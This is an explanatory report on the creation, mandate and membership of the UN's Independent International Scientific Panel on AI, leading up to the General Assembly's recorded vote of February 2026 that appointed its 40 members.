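# The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the General Assembly Vote of February 2026

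## Where the Panel came from and what it may do

On 12 February 2026 the United Nations General Assembly appointed the first 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts who assess AI research for the world's governments. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

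Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly acts through resolutions, which it adopts by a vote or, when no state asks for one, by consensus. A state can let a text pass by consensus without agreeing with it, then put its objections on record or "dissociate" itself from some passages or the whole text. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, heads the UN's permanent staff, the Secretariat, and carries out the tasks that the Assembly gives him.

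Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can only recommend action to states on a subject such as AI. Its decisions do take effect inside the UN, where it sets the budget, makes appointments and creates new bodies. The resolution that created the Panel is mostly of this internal kind. It gave the Panel a mandate and the Secretary-General a list of tasks, but it did not require any country to regulate AI or to act on anything the Panel writes. The UN's *FAQ* on the Panel states that the Panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy".

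### From an advisory body to the Global Digital Compact

The Panel grew out of a temporary group, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. Guterres had proposed such a group in 2020 and convened it in October 2023. Its members came from several sectors and served in a personal capacity. They delivered their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024.

The members based much of their case on the absence of many countries from existing talks. They checked which countries had joined each of seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the AI principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. Seven countries had joined all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. 118 countries had joined none, including 48 of the 54 African states and 44 of the 54 in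 the Asia-Pacific group. The count left out regional initiatives and the UN's own texts on AI, so it somewhat overstates how isolated those countries were, but it does show where governments with advanced AI industries had been holding their discussions.

The advisory body also pointed to a gap in knowledge between the companies that run expensive AI laboratories and everyone else, including governments. To remedy this, it proposed a scientific panel under UN auspices, and it named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation as precedents. The panel would publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and extra reports when new dangers emerged. The advisory body also proposed a twice-yearly policy dialogue where governments and others would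 compare their rules, discuss the panel's reports and voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents. Its report made five other proposals, including a global fund for AI and an exchange for technical standards.

Diplomats were already drafting plans for such a panel when the advisory body's report supplied a rationale and a detailed design. In April 2024 the ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia, who were leading talks on a new UN agreement about digital technology, sent states a first draft, according to IISD's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Outlines Objectives, Ways to Achieve Them* (2024). That draft included both an international scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on AI governance, according to *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available*, published by CADE, a civil-society project that follows UN digital negotiations.

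States adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future in New York, as an annex to a much broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, they decided to establish an independent, multidisciplinary scientific panel on AI and to begin a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They left the panel's size, membership and reporting duties to a further round of talks.

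### The negotiations of 2025

Costa Rica and Spain led that round as "co-facilitators", the UN's term for the diplomats who chair a negotiation and draft its text. They consulted states in January and February 2025 and issued a discussion document, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), on 28 February. It described a more active body than the one states eventually created. The Panel would look ahead for fast-moving technologies and give early warnings about them, start targeted research on gaps in countries' capacities, and publish in all six official UN languages. The resolution included none of these tasks, although UN officials still describe the Panel as an "early-warning system".

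The first complete text, the "zero draft", followed on 19 March. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists five readings of it between 1 April and 12 May, then four revised drafts, the last on 17 July. The drafts kept changing on who would choose the members, how the Panel would answer to states, and whether governments would negotiate their own text on AI governance.

| Text | Who chooses the members | How the Panel reports to states | What governments would agree on AI governance |
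|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; Assembly elects 40 advisers | Presents findings at the Dialogue | Nothing; the Dialogue's co-chairs write a summary |
| First revision, 15 May | A 20-person appointment committee picks 40 | Twice a year to a new "Plenary on AI" | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
| Second revision, 4 June | Secretary-General recommends 40; Assembly appoints them | Once a year to the Assembly | A chapter in the later review of the Compact |
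| Third revision, 24 June | As in the second revision | Up to twice a year to the Assembly | An Assembly resolution |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | As in the second revision | Up to twice a year to the Assembly | A negotiated declaration |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | As in the second revision | Up to twice a year to the Assembly | "Common understandings", reached through consultations |

CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes a two-tier panel, with an expert committee of 20 that would control all the output and an advisory committee of 40 that would contribute to it. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) sets out the changes the co-facilitators made in May. They merged the tiers into one panel of 40 and added two institutions. A committee would appoint the Panel's members, with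 states filling half of the committee's seats and the Secretary-General filling the other half. A Plenary on AI, a standing body under the Assembly, would meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give the Panel input.

Both were gone three weeks later. In a letter published by the United Nations (2025), the co-facilitators presented the June draft, which was shorter and plainer, as a set of proposals to bridge the points on which states diverged. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) shows that the Panel's annual report, until then described only as "policy-relevant", became "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

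In *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), the rights group Global Partners Digital called the June text "a clear regression" because it dropped the appointment committee and narrowed the role of outside groups in the Dialogue. It also reported that the Group of 77 and China, the bloc of 134 developing countries that negotiates jointly at the UN, had said it could not support the draft. The co-facilitators were under pressure from civil society to reduce state control and from the bloc to increase it.

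Outside groups had little opportunity to argue their case in person. Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*, complained that companies, academics and civil society received two invitations in eight months, each for a couple of hours. The UN calendar supports this, listing one consultation with stakeholders in February and one information session in April, along with a three-week window for written submissions.

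The hardest point late in the talks was whether governments should prepare a full General Assembly resolution on AI governance (see the last column of the table). The third revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) would have had them do so, which CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports "proved to be a contentious point". The fourth revision, also titled *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), replaced the resolution with a declaration. On 17 July Chan Valverde (2025), Costa Rica's ambassador, and her Spanish colleague put that text under a "silence procedure", under which it would count as agreed unless a state objected by 1 p.m. the next day.

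Between mid-July and late August, the negotiators weakened the July draft's declaration to "common understandings" and restored a reference to candidates nominated by states, which that draft had left out. The first change went against the Group of 77's aims, while the second supported them. In its statement at the adoption, the Group of 77 (2025) said it had sought, among other things, "a clear outcome for the dialogue" and a meaningful part in nominations.

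### Adoption without a vote, and what the United States said

The Assembly adopted the text as Resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. The presiding officer asked whether the Assembly wished to adopt it, heard no objection and declared it adopted. The Assembly's library record lists it as "Adopted without vote".

*General Assembly* (2025), an automatic transcript from the United Nations, records what states said afterwards. The American representative thanked Costa Rica and Spain for "so ably steering this text to consensus" but said the United States rejected "efforts by global bodies to assert undue influence over AI governance". It regarded the Panel as a "non-binding international independent scientific process". It dissociated itself from the resolution's references to gender and to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. It also objected to the paragraph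 on common understandings, arguing that governments did not need to agree on any and that trying to do so would make the Dialogue less frank.

The American delegation thus objected to parts of the resolution but did not oppose the creation of the Panel. It could have registered opposition that morning in August 2025 by demanding a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that, at the same meeting, the delegation demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it.

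Argentina went further than the United States and dissociated itself from the entire resolution, as it had from the Pact for the Future. Rahimi-Midani's statement that "all 193 Member States reached consensus" is therefore correct about the procedure but overstates how much they agreed. Other delegations joined the consensus with visible reluctance. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, called the process "tougher than expected" and the EU "not entirely satisfied". Iran regretted the loss of the plenary, a negotiated outcome from the Dialogue every two years, and fellowships for developing countries.

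### The Panel's mandate, clause by clause

The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), has twelve operative paragraphs. Paragraph 1 creates the Panel "within the United Nations" and sets its size at 40 members, who serve for three years and in their personal capacity. This means they speak as individual experts and take no instructions from a government or an employer. The first members' term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

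**The annual report.** The Panel's main duty is to issue "evidence-based scientific assessments", gathered into one summary report a year. The members synthesise and analyse existing research, so the mandate does not extend to running experiments or testing AI systems themselves. The report must also be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive, which means the Panel may report evidence that bears on a policy choice but may not tell governments what to choose. For instance, it could describe how reliably a certain kind of test detects dangerous abilities in an AI model, but not recommend that governments make the test compulsory. The distinction will not always be clear, since a finding that a safeguard fails can read like advice to replace it.

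The Panel's subject matter is "opportunities, risks and impacts". This wording omits "capabilities", which the advisory body and the Elements Paper had both used. The omission seems to have made little practical difference, because one of the working groups the Panel has since formed covers advances in AI science.

Between annual reports, the Panel may issue shorter **thematic briefs** on single subjects "as it deems necessary", and it chooses their subjects and timing. The Assembly did not set a number of briefs, although the advisory body had wanted a quarterly digest.

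**Leadership and working methods.** The members elect two Co-Chairs from among themselves, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three Vice-Chairs. They may set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. In March 2026 they chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as Co-Chairs.

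**Updates to the Assembly.** The Co-Chairs hold an "interactive dialogue" with the Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views". States can question and criticise, but the resolution gives them no power to amend or approve a report. The first dialogue took place on 19 June 2026.

**Selection and disclosure.** Paragraphs 2 and 3 require candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. They also require the Secretary-General to issue an open call and draw up a list of 40 people, chosen for their expertise, with geographical and gender balance taken into account. The General Assembly then appoints the members.

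**Military AI.** A clause in the preamble limits the resolution, and the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, to "the non-military domain". In early June the draft described only the Compact's own commitments as non-military. Three weeks later negotiators had extended the exclusion to the resolution, and by July to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do. Russia stressed the clause at the adoption and argued that other forums already deal with military uses, above all the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

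The exclusion of military uses is hard to apply because much AI is dual-use. A model that finds weaknesses in software can serve a hospital's security team or an army. *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), from the London think tank Chatham House, raised the problem soon after the resolution was adopted. The resolution contains no test for such cases. On a natural reading, the Panel may assess a general-purpose system's abilities and civilian risks, but not its use by armed forces. The members must judge how much of the evidence on cyberattacks they may consider.

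In paragraph 10, the General Assembly asks the Secretary-General to provide staff support "within existing resources and mandates", meaning without a new budget line. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. In paragraph 11, the Assembly encourages states, companies, foundations and other donors to give voluntarily, provided the contributions are public.

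Just before the adoption, a Secretariat official told delegates that the plan would cost $12,800 in 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year after that. The estimate was low because it excluded travel and daily allowances, which the Secretariat assumed donors would cover, and most of the cost of meetings, since nobody yet knew how many there would be or where. The British delegate called this lack of clarity regrettable. By June 2026 Bengio was asking states to fund more in-person meetings, after a retreat in Madrid that he said had helped get the first report under way.

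**Renewal.** The Assembly "may" consider and decide on the continuation of the Panel's terms when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in its eighty-second session, which runs from September 2027 to September 2028. The UN's FAQ puts the review in 2027, while Chatham House expected it in 2028. Both dates fall before the first members' term ends. The June 2025 draft had said that the Panel and the Dialogue "shall be reviewed". The change to "may" leaves unclear what happens if the Assembly takes no decision, although the resolution sets no expiry date for the Panel. The Panel's first full annual report is due only in 2027, so states may have only one or two reports to judge it by.

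### The Global Dialogue

The same resolution sets up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the yearly meeting where the Panel presents its report. Governments take part alongside companies, researchers and civil society. The agenda covers safe and trustworthy AI systems, gaps in countries' capacity, social and ethical effects, compatibility between national rules, human rights, human oversight, and open-source software, data and models. It omits one item the advisory body proposed, sharing information about serious AI incidents.

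Each Dialogue lasts at most two days and takes place alongside an existing UN event, alternating between Geneva and New York. It consists of a general session for all participants, a segment for senior government figures, the presentation of the Panel's report and thematic discussions. The President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs for each Dialogue, again one from a developed and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and afterwards write a summary on their own authority, so governments do not have to negotiate its wording.

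The UN launched the Dialogue on 25 September 2025 at a meeting in New York. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the United States was absent, although Microsoft and Meta took part. The UN set the first full session for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. That gave Panel members, appointed in mid-February, less than five months to prepare something to present, and they settled on a preliminary report.

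Only paragraph 8 of the resolution points towards an agreement between governments. It tasks the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue, planned for New York in 2027, with holding "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result will feed into the review of the Compact. This is a modest assignment compared with the drafts of June and July. A declaration is a separate document that states negotiate line by line, whereas "common understandings" might be a page of shared priorities or a paragraph in another document. The resolution does not require the Assembly to adopt them, and they would not bind states in any case.

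Still, the verb is "agree", and the parties are governments. This is why the United States singled the paragraph out in August 2025, and why Iran, from the other side, insisted on reading it in line with the prerogatives of member states. The Panel has no seat in these consultations. Its members supply evidence to the Dialogue, and whatever governments then agree among themselves is outside the Panel's mandate. Critics and supporters often discuss the two bodies together, but only the Dialogue has a route to a political text, and that route is narrow.

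### What the resolution leaves open

Resolution 79/325 has no rules of procedure for the Panel. It does not specify whether the 40 members decide by consensus or by majority, or whether a member who disagrees with a finding may publish a dissent. It does not provide for outside reviewers to check drafts before publication. It also has no rules for replacing a member who resigns, reappointing one whose term has ended, or handling a disclosed conflict of interest.

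Forty scientists can probably design a workable drafting process better than 193 delegations can, and each rule that states negotiated would have given them another way to control the Panel. But readers of a scientific assessment need to know how its authors reached their conclusions, particularly where the evidence is limited. On the day the members were appointed, the United Kingdom's representative urged them to "agree between themselves" how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the result.

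Four months later the Co-Chairs told the Assembly how the Panel had been working, in a briefing recorded in another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The members had divided themselves into seven working groups after ranking those they felt best able to contribute to. Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept the work on schedule but had no additional say over the content. Drafts and meetings were open to the whole Panel, which also met in full every week. After the Madrid retreat in April, a smaller editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group made urgent decisions about the text.

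The Panel reached its findings by consensus, which Ressa acknowledged has drawbacks. When 40 people must agree, she said, "you build toward the center", and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. Bengio added that the Panel might still create a mechanism for consulting experts and stakeholders beyond its own members. They were describing a working practice improvised under a deadline, which the members remain free to change for the 2027 report.

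## How the 40 members were chosen and who they are

The UN opened a public call for candidates on 25 September 2025, a month after the General Assembly created the Panel and on the same day the UN launched the Global Dialogue. The call closed on 31 October. People applied as individuals, with an online form and a CV of no more than three pages. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* asked for applications in English and stated that the post was unpaid.

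Panel members are unpaid, and the work takes a lot of time. Bengio told the Assembly in June 2026 that most members attended two or three meetings a week, according to the United Nations transcript, and Ressa said they had all spent more time on the Panel than they expected. Serving without pay suits professors and company researchers whose employers keep paying them, but it probably deterred some candidates at poorer institutions.

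The call was for three kinds of expertise. The first was AI itself, from the large "foundation models" behind chatbots to robotics and safety. The second was applied AI, which covered online misinformation as well as uses in medicine, agriculture and engineering. The third was related fields, including ethics, international law, public policy and the effects of AI on the economy and the environment.

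### The criteria and the role of governments

The UN General Assembly set out the selection criteria in paragraph 3 of Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). They include expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, a balance of regions and sexes, and attention to candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

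The paragraph does not exclude people who work for AI companies or governments. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), written in response to the first draft of the resolution, had recommended that most industry advice come through a separate advisory council of companies, and that each working group be allowed up to three experts with industry ties. States adopted neither idea, so a company employee can be a full member.

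The Secretary-General also had to give "due consideration to nominations from Member States", which means looking at the candidates whom states put forward but not having to pick any of them. This wording settled an argument about how much say governments should have. Tony Oweke negotiated for the Group of 77 and China and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to be more involved in nominating experts, while the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

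At least one country, Algeria, added its own step to the process. The University of Setif's *Call for Applications* told the university's researchers to submit their files for "national validation" by 20 October, before applying through the UN's website. No Algerian was among the 40. Russia's nominee, Andrei Neznamov, was appointed, though Ukraine objected. The UN's list of members does not show which others had a government's backing, so it is hard to judge how much the nominations mattered.

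### From 2,600 applications to 40 names

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and about one in 65 was chosen. In the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, Guterres says the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies conducted an "independent review" of the candidates. All three belong to the UN system and also staff the Panel's secretariat, so the review was not independent of the UN, though it may have been independent of governments and companies.

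According to the United Nations' FAQ, reviewers first assessed every candidate on expertise, and the 40 were then chosen by considering the mix of disciplines, regions, sexes and levels of development, as well as states' nominations. The FAQ does not give the candidates' scores, the weight of each criterion, the length of any shortlist or the names of the reviewers.

It also lacks a breakdown of the applicants by region or sex. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether an imbalance in the final list, such as the small number of Eastern Europeans, came from who applied or from whom the UN chose.

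Guterres sent his list to the General Assembly on 4 February 2026 as document A/80/619. It had 40 names for 40 seats, so states could only accept or refuse the whole list. They accepted it eight days later. In practice, the Secretary-General chose the members, with help from his staff and two UN agencies. The appointment committee that negotiators dropped in June 2025 would have given states a share in that choice.

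### Who the members are

The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives each person's nationality and a short biography. The 40 members come from 37 countries, because China, Germany and the United States have two each. Ressa told the Assembly there were 33 countries, and some commentators have written 40. The table sorts the members by the regional groups the UN uses for elections.

| UN regional group | Member states | Panel members | Women | Nationalities |
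|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 8 | 5 | Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 10 | 3 | China (2), India, Iran, Japan, Pakistan, Philippines, Republic of Korea, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 | 1 | Latvia, Poland, Russia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 3 | Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Saint Kitts and Nevis |
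| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15 | 7 | Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Finland, France, Germany (2), Israel, Italy, Spain, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States (2) |
| **Total** | **193** | **40** | **19** | **37 countries** |

The Panel is close to gender parity, with 19 women and 21 men, although men hold seven of the ten Asia-Pacific seats. Regions are less evenly represented. The Western group has one Panel member for every two states, compared with about one for every seven in Africa and one for every eight in Latin America and Eastern Europe. The resolution asks for balance without setting a formula, and a count based on population or numbers of AI researchers would give different results. Nineteen of the 40 Panel members are nationals of countries in the Group of 77 and China, which make up more than two-thirds of UN member states.

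The list includes nationals of rival states, among them two Americans, two Chinese, a Russian, an Iranian and an Israeli. Lennon (2026), in *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*, suggested that such a varied group might find it hard to agree. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, replied that scientists had worked together even during the Cold War. Ressa later told the Assembly that differences between nations had not been the hardest part.

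The UN says the members come from five sectors but does not assign each person to one. The next table classifies members by the main post in each biography, with one correction. The UN lists only one current post for Bernhard Schölkopf, a professorship in Zurich, but he is also a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany, according to the institute's article *Bernhard Schölkopf elected for UN AI scientific panel*.

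| Main post | Members | Who |
|---|---|---|
| University | 25 | Bengio and 24 others |
| Company | 7 | Joëlle Barral (Google DeepMind), Awa Bousso Dramé (CoastGIS), Andrei Neznamov (Sberbank), Maximilian Nickel (Meta), Román Orús (Multiverse Computing), Silvio Savarese (Salesforce), Girmaw Abebe Tadesse (Microsoft) |
| Research institute or national AI programme | 4 | Qinghua Lu (CSIRO, Australia), Bernhard Schölkopf (Max Planck), Leslie Teo (AI Singapore), Jian Wang (Zhejiang Lab, China) |
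| News organisation or non-profit | 2 | Bilal Mateen (PATH, a health charity), Maria Ressa (Rappler) |
| No employer given | 2 | Carlos Coello Coello, Haitao Song |

The categories overlap, as several professors have also founded companies and Savarese both works for Salesforce and teaches at Stanford. No member's biography lists a post in a government ministry, but some members have official advisory roles. Yutaka Matsuo chairs the Japanese government's expert committee on AI strategy, and Neznamov chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

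The members vary least by discipline. Judging by their biographies, 31 work mainly in computer science, AI or engineering. The other nine are two physicists, a philosopher, a physician, an economist, a journalist, an environmental scientist, a specialist in AI governance and a scholar of children's rights online. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, made a similar count and found "a clear bias towards computer science and engineering".

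That is a reasonable mix for judging what AI systems can do, but it is less suited to the Panel's other subjects. One of its seven working groups deals with jobs, productivity and development, and another with human rights and democracy, yet only one member has a background mainly in economics. Computer scientists also study the social effects of AI, and several members specialise in them. The Panel can consult outside economists and lawyers informally, but they would not have a vote on its findings.

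### Nationality and workplace

The UN's claim of geographical balance depends on counting members by nationality. Kherroubi Garcia also counted them by where they work. Nine work in the United States and four in the United Kingdom, and more than half of the Panel works in Europe or North America. Only three members work in Africa, compared with the eight counted as African by nationality.

Much of the shift comes from members who are nationals of developing countries and hold posts at universities in richer ones. The UN's biographies show seven such members.

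| Member | Nationality | University post in Europe or North America |
|---|---|---|
| Tegawendé Bissyandé | Burkina Faso | University of Luxembourg |
| Adji Bousso Dieng | Senegal | Princeton, United States |
| Mennatallah El-Assady | Egypt | ETH Zurich, Switzerland |
| Hoda Heidari | Iran | Carnegie Mellon, United States |
| Rita Orji | Nigeria | Dalhousie, Canada |
| Alvitta Ottley | Saint Kitts and Nevis | Washington University in St. Louis, United States |
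| Maria Ressa | Philippines | Columbia, United States |

All of this is within the rules. The resolution allows at most two members of the same nationality and two from the same institution, but it does not limit how many may work in one country. Princeton and ETH Zurich each have two professors on the Panel, the maximum.

Envoy Magazine's *The Illusion of Inclusion* argues that the pattern shows the balance is superficial. Its writer, who once worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency, says inclusion on the Panel operates "through individual mobility rather than systemic capacity". On this view, a scientist from a poor country gets a seat after moving to a rich one, while universities in the poor country gain neither influence nor expertise. The article overstates its case in places. It claims that more than two-thirds of members come from the Global North or have a second nationality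 there, but the UN publishes only one nationality per member, and by that measure about half are from the Global North. The article's claim that most members work for Northern institutions or multinational companies is better supported.

Kherroubi Garcia draws a more favourable conclusion from similar figures. He argues that people who move abroad do not stop being Senegalese or Iranian, and that knowing more than one country can improve their science. Some also keep working in both places. IDRC's *AI for Development research partners appointed to the UN’s new expert panel* reports that Bissyandé helps to run an AI research centre in Burkina Faso alongside his post in Luxembourg. IDRC, a Canadian development agency, funds the centre. If he counts as working in Africa, the continent has four members by workplace.

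Counting members by where they work also has flaws. Tadesse counts towards Africa because he works in Kenya, but he runs a Microsoft laboratory there. Institutions also claim the same person for different countries. IDRC calls Orji one of two Canadians on the Panel, though the UN lists her as Nigerian. When the UN appointed Anna Korhonen, who is listed as Finnish, a senior official at the University of Cambridge said she would be a fantastic representative for "UK research as a whole".

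The two counts support a narrower claim than the UN's. The Panel has many members who know developing countries first-hand, but relatively few whose laboratories, students and research funding are there. This could affect which evidence they know about, because a survey of existing research draws most easily on well-funded and widely cited work. In June 2026, the EU asked how the Panel would take account of research from "less resourced institutions". Ressa told the meeting that the Global South was "very well represented" and had pressed for attention to AI's opportunities. Her remark was about the members, and it left the EU's question about institutions largely open.

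### The Co-Chairs

The Panel held its first meeting online on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Ressa as Co-Chairs. Together they have technical and social expertise.

Yoshua Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks that underlie modern AI. The UN describes him as the world's most cited computer scientist. In recent years he has focused on the dangers of advanced AI, and he is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that researches safer systems.

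When he joined the UN Panel, Bengio was already chairing the International AI Safety Report, an international assessment that governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit of 2023. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), summarises research on general-purpose AI and was written with help from more than 100 experts. Balaraman Ravindran, of the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, is also a member of the Panel.

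Maria Ressa co-founded the Philippine news website Rappler and shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize for defending freedom of expression. She is not a scientist, but she has long experience of misinformation and online harms, which the open call listed among its subjects. She told the Assembly that she once received an average of 90 hate messages an hour and then faced legal cases. She also teaches at Columbia University's school of international affairs.

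The Panel seems to have left its Vice-Chair posts empty, at least in its first months. The member list in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, marks only the two Co-Chairs, and the official members' page mentions no Vice-Chairs.

### Praise and criticism

Many governments were pleased with the selection. At the appointment meeting in February, Mexico's representative praised the "solid balance" of technical, disciplinary and geographic perspectives and the care taken over the process, the United Nations reported. Four months later, Brazil welcomed the choice of Teresa Ludermir, a Brazilian computer scientist, and Poland's delegate said the country was "happy and proud" to have a citizen on the Panel. Governments evidently still pay attention to members' nationalities, although members serve in a personal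 capacity.

Oweke, who has inside knowledge of the negotiations, called the members "an impressive array of experts" who could combine knowledge of the most advanced AI with analysis of its effects on society. He also had doubts, because four of the 40 work mainly for large American technology companies and most members are unfamiliar with UN politics and procedure. That unfamiliarity matters more than it would in an established body, because the members had to devise their own working methods while meeting mostly online.

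A sharper criticism followed the preliminary report in July. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that the report gave prominence to the most advanced AI and to catastrophic risk, and much less space to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They noted that these priorities matched the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members. Without questioning anyone's integrity, they objected that readers could not tell whether the emphasis came from the evidence or from the choice of members.

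The match is some evidence that the membership shaped the report, but not proof. Researchers who study catastrophic risk may have joined the Panel because the subject deserves attention, and the report also has chapters on human rights, children and the economy. Tucker and colleagues asked the Panel to publish how it selects and ranks its topics. The UN could also publish how it selected the members, before it recruits the next ones for the term that begins in 2029. That account could include the weight given to each criterion and a regional breakdown of the 2,600 applicants.

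## What happened in the vote of 12 February 2026

The General Assembly took up Guterres's list of 40 names on the afternoon of 12 February 2026, at a meeting that lasted 41 minutes, according to the webcast entry in the United Nations' *Assemblée générale* (2026). It first appointed Carolina Fernández Opazo of Mexico and Paul Hanna of the United States to the Joint Inspection Unit, which evaluates and investigates UN agencies. It made these appointments without a vote, as it often does when filling UN posts.

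When the meeting reached the Panel, the United States asked for a recorded vote, in which the UN publishes each state's choice. Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, told delegates that her government had a "strong objection to the establishment" of the Panel "as currently constituted" and thought it went beyond the UN's mandate. She also complained about "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members, according to the Associated Press article *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

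Uruguay replied for the Group of 77 and China, supporting the list and regretting "that a vote has been called on such an important matter". In the full statement, published by the Group of 77, the bloc said it had always wanted a transparent, inclusive and merit-based process, but it praised Guterres only for the geographical range of his candidates. It did not answer Lovelace's complaint or say whether the process had been transparent.

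The Assembly then appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, the Associated Press reported.

Most speeches came after the result. According to the United Nations summary, Spain spoke first, also on behalf of Costa Rica, with which it had led the 2025 negotiations. Spain offered to host the Panel's first in-person meeting, which took place as a retreat in Madrid in April. El Salvador spoke for itself and Estonia, the Co-Chairs of the Global Dialogue, and promised to coordinate with the Panel. Cyprus welcomed the Panel on behalf of the European Union and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel, South Korea and Ukraine.

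The United Kingdom, China and Iran then offered advice to the new members. Ukraine explained its abstention. Mexico, like Uruguay, objected to the vote itself, saying it "very much" regretted the request for a vote "on the list as a whole". If nobody had requested a vote, the 40 members would have started work with the formal consent of every member state, as the two inspectors did.

### What the Assembly decided

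The vote decided who would sit on the Panel. The Assembly had already created the Panel without a vote on 26 August 2025, through Resolution 79/325, which left the appointment of members for later. News outlets, including The Jakarta Post in *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel* (2025), reported this at the time.

Six months later, several outlets mistook the appointment of the Panel's members for its creation. Yeni Şafak's *UN establishes global AI scientific panel; US votes no, Türkiye secures seat* (2026) said that the Assembly had approved "the creation" of the Panel by "passing the resolution". Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) made the same mistake in its headline, although the article correctly said that the UN had appointed the members. "Safety panel" is also too narrow, since the mandate covers opportunities as well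 as risks.

On 12 February 2026, the Assembly appointed 40 people to a Panel already "established within the United Nations", as Guterres put it in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. It did not pass any resolution that day. The Assembly numbers its resolutions in sequence, and the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' list of the session's resolutions and votes, *UN General Assembly, 80th session* (2026), goes from number 246 on 30 December 2025 to number 247 on 10 March 2026.

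The mistake makes the vote look more consequential than it was. If the Assembly had rejected the list, the Panel would still have existed, with the same mandate and 40 empty seats. Abolishing it would have taken a new resolution. The mistake is understandable, though, because Lovelace had objected to the Panel's "establishment".

Resolution 79/325 has no procedure for a rejected list and sets no date for the appointments, which are to be made "in a time-bound manner". If the Assembly had rejected the list, Guterres would presumably have had to propose other names, perhaps after another open call. The first call, the review of candidates and the appointment had taken four and a half months. A similar delay would have left the new members almost no time to prepare for the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July, and could have prevented the Panel from producing its first report.

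On 12 February, 117 states voted for the list and 2 voted against. On most questions the Assembly needs only a majority of the states that vote for or against, ignoring abstentions and absences, so 60 votes would have been enough. The list would have passed by 117 to 76 even if every other UN member had voted against it.

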